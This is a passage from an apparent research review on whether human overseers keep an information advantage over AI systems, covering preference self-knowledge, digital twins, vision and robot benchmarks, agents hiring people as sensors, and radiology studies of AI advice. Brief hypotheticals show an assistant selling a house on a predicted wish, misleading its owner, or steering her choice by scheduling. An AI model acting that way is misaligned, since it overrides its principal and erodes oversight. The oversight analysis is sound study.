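None of these experiments shows that people were wrong about what they preferred when they chose. Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text that they had little reason to care about, and they could not look back at the two responses side by side. The results are more worrying for any procedure that asks an overseer to confirm an earlier decision, because she may approve something she had rejected.

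Morris and colleagues found that people know quite a lot about their own preferences. In two of their studies, participants made 100 choices between homes that differed on nine features, such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers also estimated these weights by fitting statistical models to the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. In a similar study with films, the correlation was 0.57.

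To test whether participants were just inferring the weights from their own behaviour, the researchers paid other people to study the choices and guess the weights. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that someone watching them can't easily work out.

This does not show that they know more than an AI could. The researchers treated the weights from the fitted models as the correct answers, and those models used only the choices. The experiment can therefore show an advantage over human observers, but not over a good algorithm with the same record of choices.

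### How well AI predicts individual answers

Researchers have tested AI's predictions more directly with digital twins, which are language models that use information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. People do not always repeat their own answers, so researchers also ask them the same questions again after about two weeks.

For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers withheld some of these questions from the LLM digital twins that simulated the participants. When people answered the withheld questions a second time, their answers agreed with their first by 81.7% on average. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives as about 87.7% of the human benchmark.

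That makes the twins sound better than they are. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, so the hundreds of further answers given to the twins made almost no difference to accuracy. Those answers helped somewhat in predicting how people differ from one another, but the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic model.

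More recent results are better for AI. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults, and have since rerun their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. They tested it on the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances:

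| Method of prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Measured from the 59.3% that anyone could get by guessing the most common answer, Claude covered about two thirds of the distance to people's own consistency, and the specially trained model nearly four fifths. (Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth owns shares in it.)

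The same approach failed when participants played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. Given the interview and survey answers, Claude predicted their choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

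These results give some support to what Bridgers and colleagues said about completely new situations. The survey covers familiar subjects such as politics, religion and family, and the answers to about half of its questions were stated in the interviews or could be inferred from them. Peng and colleagues used less familiar questions and got much weaker results, although they also used earlier models. Neither study tested the choices that matter most here, in which people face something unlike anything they have talked about before.

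An AI can predict a person's answers correctly more often than those answers agree with each other. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no the other 20%, at random. Two of her answers will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but an AI that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. This doesn't settle whether her usual answer should prevail over the one she gives today.

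### What survives perfect prediction

Calling someone the authority on what she wants can mean that she knows what she wants now, that she can form a new wish, or that she has the right to decide. Suppose a woman inherits her mother's house, and her AI assistant can correctly predict everything she would say about it.

If she already wants to keep the house, the assistant knows this too. She still knows it, and she may have learned it in a way that nobody else can. But she no longer has an information advantage, because asking her would tell the assistant nothing new.

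She may not have a wish yet, and might form one only by visiting the house and talking to her brother. The assistant can predict what she would decide, so her ability to make up her mind gives her no information advantage either. But if the assistant sells the house because of that prediction, it acts on a wish she has never had. Which wish she forms also depends on what happens to her. She might decide to keep the house if she visits in June and to sell it if she visits in January, so an assistant that schedules the visit can choose her wish. Better prediction makes this easier, so the better the assistant predicts, the more her ability to form new wishes needs protection.

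She still has the right to decide, because that right never depended on her knowing more than anyone else. An estate agent who is certain she would accept an offer still can't sign the contract for her. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* separates authority from knowledge in a similar way. It describes a plan for AI systems to handle the risks from powerful AI while people keep control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed.

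A right to decide does not by itself help anyone catch mistakes. If the assistant misleads her about the state of the roof, her signature shows that she agreed to the sale, but not that she would want it if she knew the facts. The right also gives the assistant no reason to wait for her answer. Steiner pointed out that designers can't count on an AI's ignorance of human behaviour to make it accept correction, which matters for assistance games in which only the person knows the goal.

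When a person's own judgment sets the standard, it is also hard to measure whether oversight works. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers says her team at Google DeepMind studies fact-checking partly because the correct answers are arguably more objective than judgments of preference or quality. People have no special authority on factual questions, so an overseer's contribution depends entirely on what she knows and how well she uses it.

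## The view that AI will acquire the senses and context it lacks

People often know more than an algorithm simply because it was given so little information, such as the nine items in the emergency-room score. Those who expect AI to acquire what it lacks think that most human advantages come from such gaps in data or equipment, and that organisations will fill them because a better-informed system is more useful. An AI system could gain sensors of its own, read existing records, or pay people to go and look.

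### Interpreting images

A camera helps only if the system can interpret its images, and leading models still make most of their elementary mistakes in interpreting images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that at least one leading model had got wrong and that at least three out of four people could answer. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped each question with three close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception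 accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

The best models still do better on these questions than individual people, who got 90.8% of the original questions right with pen and paper. People's remaining advantage is that they make different mistakes, so a person might notice an error that all the models miss. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the models were the reverse. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got about 2% of the questions wrong on almost every attempt, so asking it again would not have helped. Asking a different model might not have helped either, because models tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

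But this lead is in capability, because a model that overlooks the steam in the picture still has all the information it needs. Better models can therefore remove the lead, and are doing so quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on answering groups of visual questions correctly on all 16 tries, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Longer reasoning helps much less. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

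Models have further to go on harder visual tests. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 questions in all three runs, including 62% of the counting questions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, while the best model, GPT-5.5, which is now several versions out of date, scored 10.6%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause. In 53% of them the model misread what was visible, and in 41% it failed to infer something the image implied but did not show, such as a person's intent. A teacher relies heavily on such inferences when she looks up at her class.

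### Sending a robot

However well a system interprets images, it cannot see into a room that has no camera. Someone can install one, or a robot can go where nobody thought to put one. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected device, although slow responses and doubts about reliability still limit them.

Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with a head camera and two three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. The models did badly at household chores. In 90 attempts they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry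 in the washing machine. But every model walked the robot to its destination on every attempt at the navigation task.

The walking matters more for oversight, because checking on a room mostly requires getting there and looking. People keep an advantage where looking involves handling things, such as lifting a lid or pressing on a patient's abdomen. The simulation also can't show whether a robot would notice something nobody had planned for, since a simulated room contains only what its designers put there.

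These skills are improving fast. In tests described on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that handled the movements. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026, general-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months.

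Results from real workplaces are narrower. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot running the model picked and packed items with a 96% success rate (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). This suggests that people are already only slightly better than robots at handling objects in a repetitive job at a fixed workplace. We can't tell from this whether the robot would notice what a worker at the same bench would, such as an odd smell or a colleague who looks unwell.

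People may also think a task requires a sense that it doesn't. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of robot challenges says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after training on demonstrations in which people steered a robot through the task. What people feel with their hands apparently has enough visible effects for robots to do these tasks by sight. The robots also learned a skill from the demonstrations that few people could put into words.

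### Reading what people have recorded

AI systems can get much local context without a robot, because somebody has already written it down. A doctor's order for a scan includes a short clinical history to guide the radiologist, but these histories are often incomplete. Serapio, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write better ones from the notes in patients' medical records, in *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*.

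Twenty radiologists compared clinical histories written for 241 examinations by the referring clinician, a radiologist and two language models. They gave the top mark for comprehensiveness to 37% of the histories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28% of those by Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. For factual accuracy, the figures were 68% and 60%. Both models scored significantly higher than the referring clinicians on both measures. The radiologists put Claude's history first in 44% of their overall rankings, more often than any other.

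The referring clinicians had presumably met the patients, yet they passed on less information than models given only the notes. Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology*, a summary by the same research group, describes the models as surfacing information already in the medical record. Both models date from 2024, so current ones might do even better.

However, the experiment covers only recorded context. Clinicians wrote those notes, so the models depended indirectly on human observation. Radiologists rating a history also cannot rate it lower for omitting something that nobody recorded. A doctor who saw a patient wince on the stairs but didn't note it still knows something that the model does not.

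Outside medicine, people are giving AI agents access to their messages, calendars and files. Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at the University of Cambridge, describes one case in his Noema essay *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (2026). An app developer told his agent everything he could about his goals, business, relationships and history. Bhatt points out that an agent may be able to infer from message history alone who knows what and who replies fastest. An agent that reads a whole office's messages could have more local context than anyone who works there. If the caretaker once complained by email that the ramp floods, the agent can find the complaint, while a new manager would probably not know about it. But if the ramp flooded this morning and nobody has mentioned it yet, the agent has to get someone to look.

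### Paying people to look

AI agents work with digitised information, and they get stuck when a task requires them to observe the physical world. Bhatt calls this limit the observation gap. For example, a car insurer's AI agent can open a claim after a minor accident, but it needs the driver to photograph the damage.

Programs use one another through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests each program will answer. Bhatt argues that AI agents now use people in much the same way, and calls the set of requests that an agent can make to a person a Human API. The agent might ask someone to listen for a dripping tap, check whether a wound is healing or gauge the mood in a negotiation. A single response can let the agent take a long series of actions. After a patient has the MRI scan that her agent booked, the agent can compare it with earlier images, order blood tests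 and arrange a specialist's appointment without asking her anything else.

RentAHuman, a startup founded in 2026, runs a marketplace where agents can hire people for physical tasks. It has attracted a lot of attention, but it is unclear how much work people do through it. In February 2026 Semafor, citing WIRED, reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one that offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder reports reaching 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue, or four cents per user, within two weeks. None of these figures measures completed jobs, and recurring revenue may leave out one-off payments for work.

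Some of the jobs have little to do with observation, such as Semafor's other examples, delivering CBD gummies and playing exhibition badminton. RentAHuman has also hired people to record household chores for robot training, and these recordings will help remove the advantage those people are paid for. Agents can also get observations without a marketplace or fee. Bhatt mentions one that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and the staff who picked up answered.

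### Sensors and overseers

Bhatt denies that hiring people keeps them in charge, though it does keep them involved. A clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, but one who only checks for a fever when prompted is "functioning as a thermometer". Bhatt describes this as a move from being in the loop to being on call. The person still supplies a fact that the AI lacks, but she no longer oversees the AI, because it chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer.

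Bhatt is mainly concerned about the loss of authority, but the arrangement can also waste information. Suppose an agent that manages a block of flats pays a passer-by to photograph a crack in the basement wall, and while she is there she smells gas. The agent had no reason to ask about gas, and it won't find out if the job form accepts only a photograph. Hired observers can settle questions an agent already has, but they are much less help with problems it hasn't thought of, which is where an overseer is most useful. A box for other remarks would recover some of the lost information, but it would not give her the authority to stop the agent from sending in builders with power tools.

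Sometimes an agent asks a person for approval instead of an observation, which looks more like oversight. In one of Bhatt's examples, an agent ranks job applicants and asks a person to approve its first choice. She could face a discrimination claim if the choice was biased, but she can't tell whether it was if she has seen only the ranking. In that case, her approval mainly shifts the legal risk to her.

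Bhatt also expects people to become worse sensors as requests increase. A content moderator who receives too many flagged posts may start approving everything, and constant small confirmations may erode professional judgment. Bhatt offers no measurements for either prediction. He proposes logging every request that an agent makes to a person and capping the number per hour. This would protect people's attention, but answering fewer narrow questions would not make anyone more of an overseer.

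### What might stay out of reach

In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei expects machines to overtake people in physical skill but thinks some private knowledge will remain available only to people. Wei's examples are matchmaking, venture capital and high-end property, where people often hear of an opportunity only by being in the right circles. Wei sees no way for AI to win where those circles guard the critical knowledge closely.

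This argument is stronger than an appeal to human senses because it explains why the gap might persist. Hayek's estate agent would lose her income if everyone knew what she knows. But the argument holds only while everyone who shares the secrets keeps them from AI. An estate agent who lets an AI assistant read her mail has shared her clients' secrets with it. She has a reason to do this if her competitors' assistants save them time. Wei also expects machines to gain access to some kinds of private knowledge. And secrets kept within a small circle help little with oversight unless the overseer belongs to that circle.

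Monitoring can keep information out of the record. Bhatt notes that people who know an AI is observing them may censor themselves or stop raising inconvenient truths. If employees learn that an agent reads every office message, they may start discussing a difficult client over lunch instead, which would leave less information in the messages.

Bhatt also expects the observation gap to last because he thinks what agents need to know grows faster than hardware can follow, though robots and wearable devices may close parts of the gap. This is plausible, since an agent that takes over a building needs to know about ramps and boilers that didn't matter when it only managed a calendar. But Bhatt makes the claim in a single sentence without evidence, and robots have improved quickly since he wrote it in March 2026. Even if he is right, the claim implies only that people will still be needed to go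 and look, and they could all be doing no more than supplying readings, as a thermometer does.

Legal and privacy limits can keep out even a sensor that would work well. A patient may accept a nurse in the room but refuse a camera. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to notify people when they obtain personal data about them indirectly. Bhatt points out that no law yet covers bystanders whom someone else's agent has profiled without their knowledge. The EU's Platform Work Directive makes work assignment by software more transparent, but he thinks people whom agents hire as observers still need a minimum rate of pay and a right to refuse tasks that invade privacy. The existing rules that Bhatt describes mostly require disclosure, and an organisation that discloses what it collects can often go on collecting it. These rules therefore make context slower and more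 expensive for AI to acquire, but not permanently unavailable.

An organisation may also deliberately withhold information from its AI. Bhatt's example is keeping demographic data from a hiring agent, which may prevent discrimination. This gives humans an advantage that can last as long as the organisation keeps withholding the information and the AI can't infer it from its other data.

### When the AI has the better view

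An AI system that acquires sensors can end up observing more than its human overseer. Wei describes taking control of a self-driving Tesla a few times because it seemed to be going into the wrong lane, then finding that the car had been right. He says one of the car's advantages is that it "sees in every direction at once". A few incidents with one driver are weak evidence about how well the car drives, but its cameras do cover every side continuously, while a driver looks one way at a time. Similarly, an office agent that reads everyone's messages could see more than any employee who reads only her own.

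The AI then has the information advantage, and the overseer is like Meehl's equation, which did not include the broken leg. When she disagrees with the system, the most likely explanation may be that it has observed something she hasn't. She can ask what it observed, but she has to trust the answer unless she has another source of information.

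## The view that people lose their advantage once they see AI advice

When an overseer's answer differs from an AI system's, she has to decide how much to change hers. Some researchers think people usually misjudge this, so a fact that only the overseer knows may have little effect on the final decision. The best evidence comes from radiology, because researchers can control what each doctor sees.

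### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose cases from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the patient's chest X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

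The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only X-rays, so the history gave radiologists an information advantage. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is often pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause.

Radiologists used a slider to report how likely each condition was. Five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history, supplied the answers that the researchers treated as correct. A radiologist's error was the distance between her probability and the specialists' answer.

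By a standard measure of accuracy, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own reading did better than 86% of them, so using both could improve accuracy. The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, although radiologists gave probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions.

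This average includes both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that the condition was absent. Someone who weighs evidence correctly won't do worse on average with more of it, because she can ignore it. So the radiologists must have combined the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

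### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists make two errors. The first, automation neglect, is giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. The second, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's evidence and their own as independent, when the two overlap considerably because both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 1. The X-ray favours disease 4 to 1, and the history counts against it 3 to 1. The radiologist should conclude that the odds are 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. The AI then reports that the X-ray favours disease 4 to 1. If it has picked up only what she has already noticed, its report adds no evidence and she should stay at 57%. If she counts the report as new evidence, she multiplies by 4 again, gets odds of 16 to 3, and answers 84%.

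The right answer from the X-ray alone would have been 80%, and the history should have brought her down to 57%. Instead she ends up above 80%, further off than if she had read only the X-ray. She took into account the history, which the AI didn't know, but double counting more than cancelled its effect.

To measure both errors, the researchers fitted this equation to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without the AI)

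Someone who weighs evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. Of the three versions the researchers compared, the best-fitting one assumes that radiologists ignore the overlap, and gives b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would answer 65%. Because she distrusts the AI, she avoids most of the error that double counting would cause. If someone persuaded her to trust the AI more without teaching her to allow for the overlap, she might do worse.

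Automation neglect is fairly harmless on its own. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so when its prediction changes her decision, she can expect the change to be an improvement. Ignoring the overlap can move her in the wrong direction. The researchers estimated that this happened in 21.5% of readings, where the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 24.7%, where their theory predicted a benefit, it reduced the error by 0.111. In the remaining 53.8%, radiologists moved in the right direction but may have gone too far, and the error rose by 0.033. Weighted by their shares, these effects nearly cancel, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

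The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and they inferred the radiologists' reasoning from their answers. But the evidence that uncertain predictions did harm doesn't depend on the equation, and automation neglect alone could not have caused that harm.

### Why most cases should go to one party

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should judge each case, given the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction improved radiologists' answers, but the AI did better still on its own. When it was unsure, radiologists did best without seeing its prediction. So a radiologist with AI advice is the best choice in only a few cases.

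If missing a disease does enough harm, the best policy is to give radiologists about half the cases, most of them without the AI's prediction. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every case, this reduces the harm from wrong decisions and saves about half the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would be to have them read many more cases with AI advice.

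This routing protects private information in the cases that radiologists decide but loses it in the cases left to the AI, where nobody reads the patient's history. Suppose a patient's X-ray looks normal to the AI but her history is alarming. The policy would leave her case to the AI, because it assigns cases using only the AI's prediction. To catch such patients, an organisation would need a person or another system to read the history before deciding who judges the X-ray.

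### Less attention to the history

A radiologist can also lose the benefit of the clinical history by paying less attention to it. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment that likewise varied radiologists' access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's prediction, the pattern reversed, and their assessments in those cases moved further from the fully informed answer.

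Some loss would be reasonable if the AI makes the reading of the image more precise, because that leaves less uncertainty for the history to resolve. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as this can explain. The loss appeared whether the diagnosis was clear or ambiguous, and only the most skilled radiologists avoided it. Radiologists engaged less with the history and kept their assessments closer to the AI's prediction, though they did not become less active.

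Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in how much the history helped with and without the AI. Both results can be right if AI advice reduces the benefit of the history in the minority of cases where the history matters most. A finding about those cases is less secure than an overall average, because cases that show a large benefit in one condition will tend to show a smaller one in another by chance alone, though chance would not normally turn the benefit into a loss.

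The two explanations call for different remedies. People who double-count the X-ray need to learn how to combine evidence. People who have barely looked at the history need a reason to read it, so a hospital could, for instance, show it to them before revealing the AI's prediction.

### Trusting AI too little and too much

Other experiments with radiologists have found the opposite of automation neglect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes one in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that in cases where the AI had missed something, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 32% higher without the AI than with it. Such tests contain far more AI mistakes than a clinic would normally see (of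 Hall's 60 mammograms, 14 were AI misses and another 14 were false alarms), so they are better evidence of how people react to a mistake than of how much harm AI advice does overall.

In hospitals, it is hard to tell sensible trust in AI advice from excessive trust. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after the hospitals introduced an AI tool, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%. The drop could mean that they had learned the tool was usually right, or that they had stopped checking it so carefully. Even after five years with the same tool, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all.

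Part of the variation may come from how accurately people judge their own ability. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, finds that radiologists' gains from AI assistance depend on their ability and on whether their beliefs about that ability are accurate. A hospital that wants to keep the benefit of its doctors' knowledge therefore can't simply tell them all to trust the AI more, or less.

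### Reminding people what the AI lacks

Pointing out to people which of their information is private might help them use it better. In Holstein and colleagues' house-price experiment, participants could see eight features of each house, three of which the model lacked: the rating of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Some participants received no reminder of this, some received a single notice at the start, and the rest also saw a notice beside every house. The reminders did not improve accuracy overall, but their effects varied between participants.

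The repeated notices brought experienced house-hunters' estimates closer to a combination of the model's figure and the missing features, as the researchers had hoped. Without constant reminders, some of these house-hunters dismissed the model altogether. One participant who had seen only the initial notice wrote that the model's predictions were no help, "especially since they were missing information".

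The single notice, however, made less experienced participants less accurate. They learned from it, for example, that the model had no information about the heating, but not that heating hardly matters given the other features. To correct an AI's answer, an overseer needs to know both that a fact is missing and how much it should change the answer.

The same experiment is also good evidence against the view that people waste what they know, since participants' estimates were on average about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model's. But conditions were favourable, because participants had practised on 12 houses, learned the true price after each guess, and had only eight features to consider. An overseer who learns months later, or never, whether she was right has much less chance to find out how useful her private information is.

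### The record across many experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 better than people without AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this research in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when people were stronger. More hopefully, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

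More recent work has not supported that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than unaided people, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The results varied widely between experiments, but better AI has evidently not been enough to make the combination outperform the better of the two on average.

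Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits the radiology result that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone. However, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

These averages don't show how often people had information the AI lacked. If someone without such information overrules a better-informed AI, the pair does worse, but the person hasn't wasted any private knowledge. The meta-analyses are therefore strong evidence that people use AI advice badly, but much weaker evidence that they waste facts the AI lacks. The radiology experiments are more useful for testing the second claim, because the researchers know which radiologists had the patient's history.

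### Judging first, and asking a second person

An overseer could form her own judgment before she sees the AI's. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the two errors from these readings and those of 33 other radiologists, who also saw each patient with and without the AI. Committing to a judgment first therefore did not lead radiologists to combine it correctly with the AI's.

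Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, judges the case and breaks the tie.

To compare the tree with ordinary AI advice, the researchers reused 41,809 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. They calculated the decisions the tree would have produced by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI, rather than running it live. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

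The reason lies in how people handle disagreement. When the AI was right and a person's own answer was wrong, the person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, whereas a second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, the person rejected its advice 80% of the time, but a second person upheld the right answer only 47% of the time. In an average 100 cases, the AI was right in 21 disagreements and the person in 13. Multiplying these figures out gives the following rough results for the 34 disagreements:

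| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI was right (of 21) | Right when the person was right (of 13) | Total right (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, without advice | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On these averages, the tree does no better than letting the AI settle every disagreement, though this varies between datasets. The tree outperforms ordinary advice mainly because people are reluctant to change their answers and the AI is usually right.

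The tree has a serious drawback for an overseer with private knowledge. Of the 13 answers on which people were right and the AI was wrong, people who saw the advice kept about 10, while the tree kept only about 6. The second person may not know what the first one knows. If the caretaker objects to an AI's delivery plan because the ramp floods, and the colleague who breaks the tie has never heard about the flooding, the plan will probably go ahead. The tree would work better if the caretaker could tell the colleague about the flooding, but then their judgments would no longer be independent.

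The tree is also unsuited to overseers who are much weaker than the AI. If two people are each right 60% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently, Berger and colleagues' formula gives the tree an accuracy of 79%, which is much better than either person alone but much worse than the AI alone. In one dataset, where people detected fake hotel reviews barely better than chance, the tree did worse than some forms of advice with explanations.

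### Deciding when to show the advice

An organisation could instead let the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and leave the rest to people, with or without the AI's advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested such policies on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. The AI, GPT-4o, had no web access.

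The researchers first showed 1,501 people the AI's probability for each statement and measured how often they were right at each level. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they were adding something. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by simply following it. The researchers used these results to design several policies, then tested them on a new group:

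| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's advice | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with its advice | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its advice | 74.9% |

Showing the advice is clearly better if a person has to make every decision. But if the AI can decide the cases it is confident about, showing people its advice on the rest adds only 0.2 percentage points, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a statistical formula that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%. In this task, then, people's contribution came almost entirely from judging the cases the AI was unsure about.

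The fact-checkers also made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI's evidence roughly the weight it deserved but were far too confident in their own. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. If so, a remedy that works for one group could fail for the other.

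Hiding uncertain advice can have its own drawbacks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withholds some of its predictions from clinicians and found less harm from over-reliance but more missed cases.

People's help also becomes less valuable as AI improves. The researchers recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its advice as they had to GPT-4o's. The share of statements that the policy leaves to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Web access explains little of this, because without it the gain was still only 0.7 points. The statements concerned public facts, so a better model could remove most of the participants' advantage. It would not remove an advantage that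 came from unrecorded information, such as a patient's undocumented symptoms.

These remedies are easiest to apply when a person can give a short answer without seeing the AI's. An overseer who reviews a long plan or a computer program can't judge it before reading it, and she may be unable to produce her own for comparison. She could still first list what she knows about the situation, such as that the ramp floods, and then check the plan against that list. None of these experiments tested whether that would help.

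## How often people catch what AI misses in oversight tasks

An overseer can improve on an AI system only in cases that the system gets wrong and the overseer gets right. The experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers show how easily people get such cases wrong once they see the AI's answer. They show less about how common such cases are in AI oversight work, such as reading a log to decide whether an AI agent has misbehaved. Three studies since 2025, all led or co-led by Rishub Jain, now at Sampura Research, have measured this and tested whether anyone can tell in advance which cases should go to a person.

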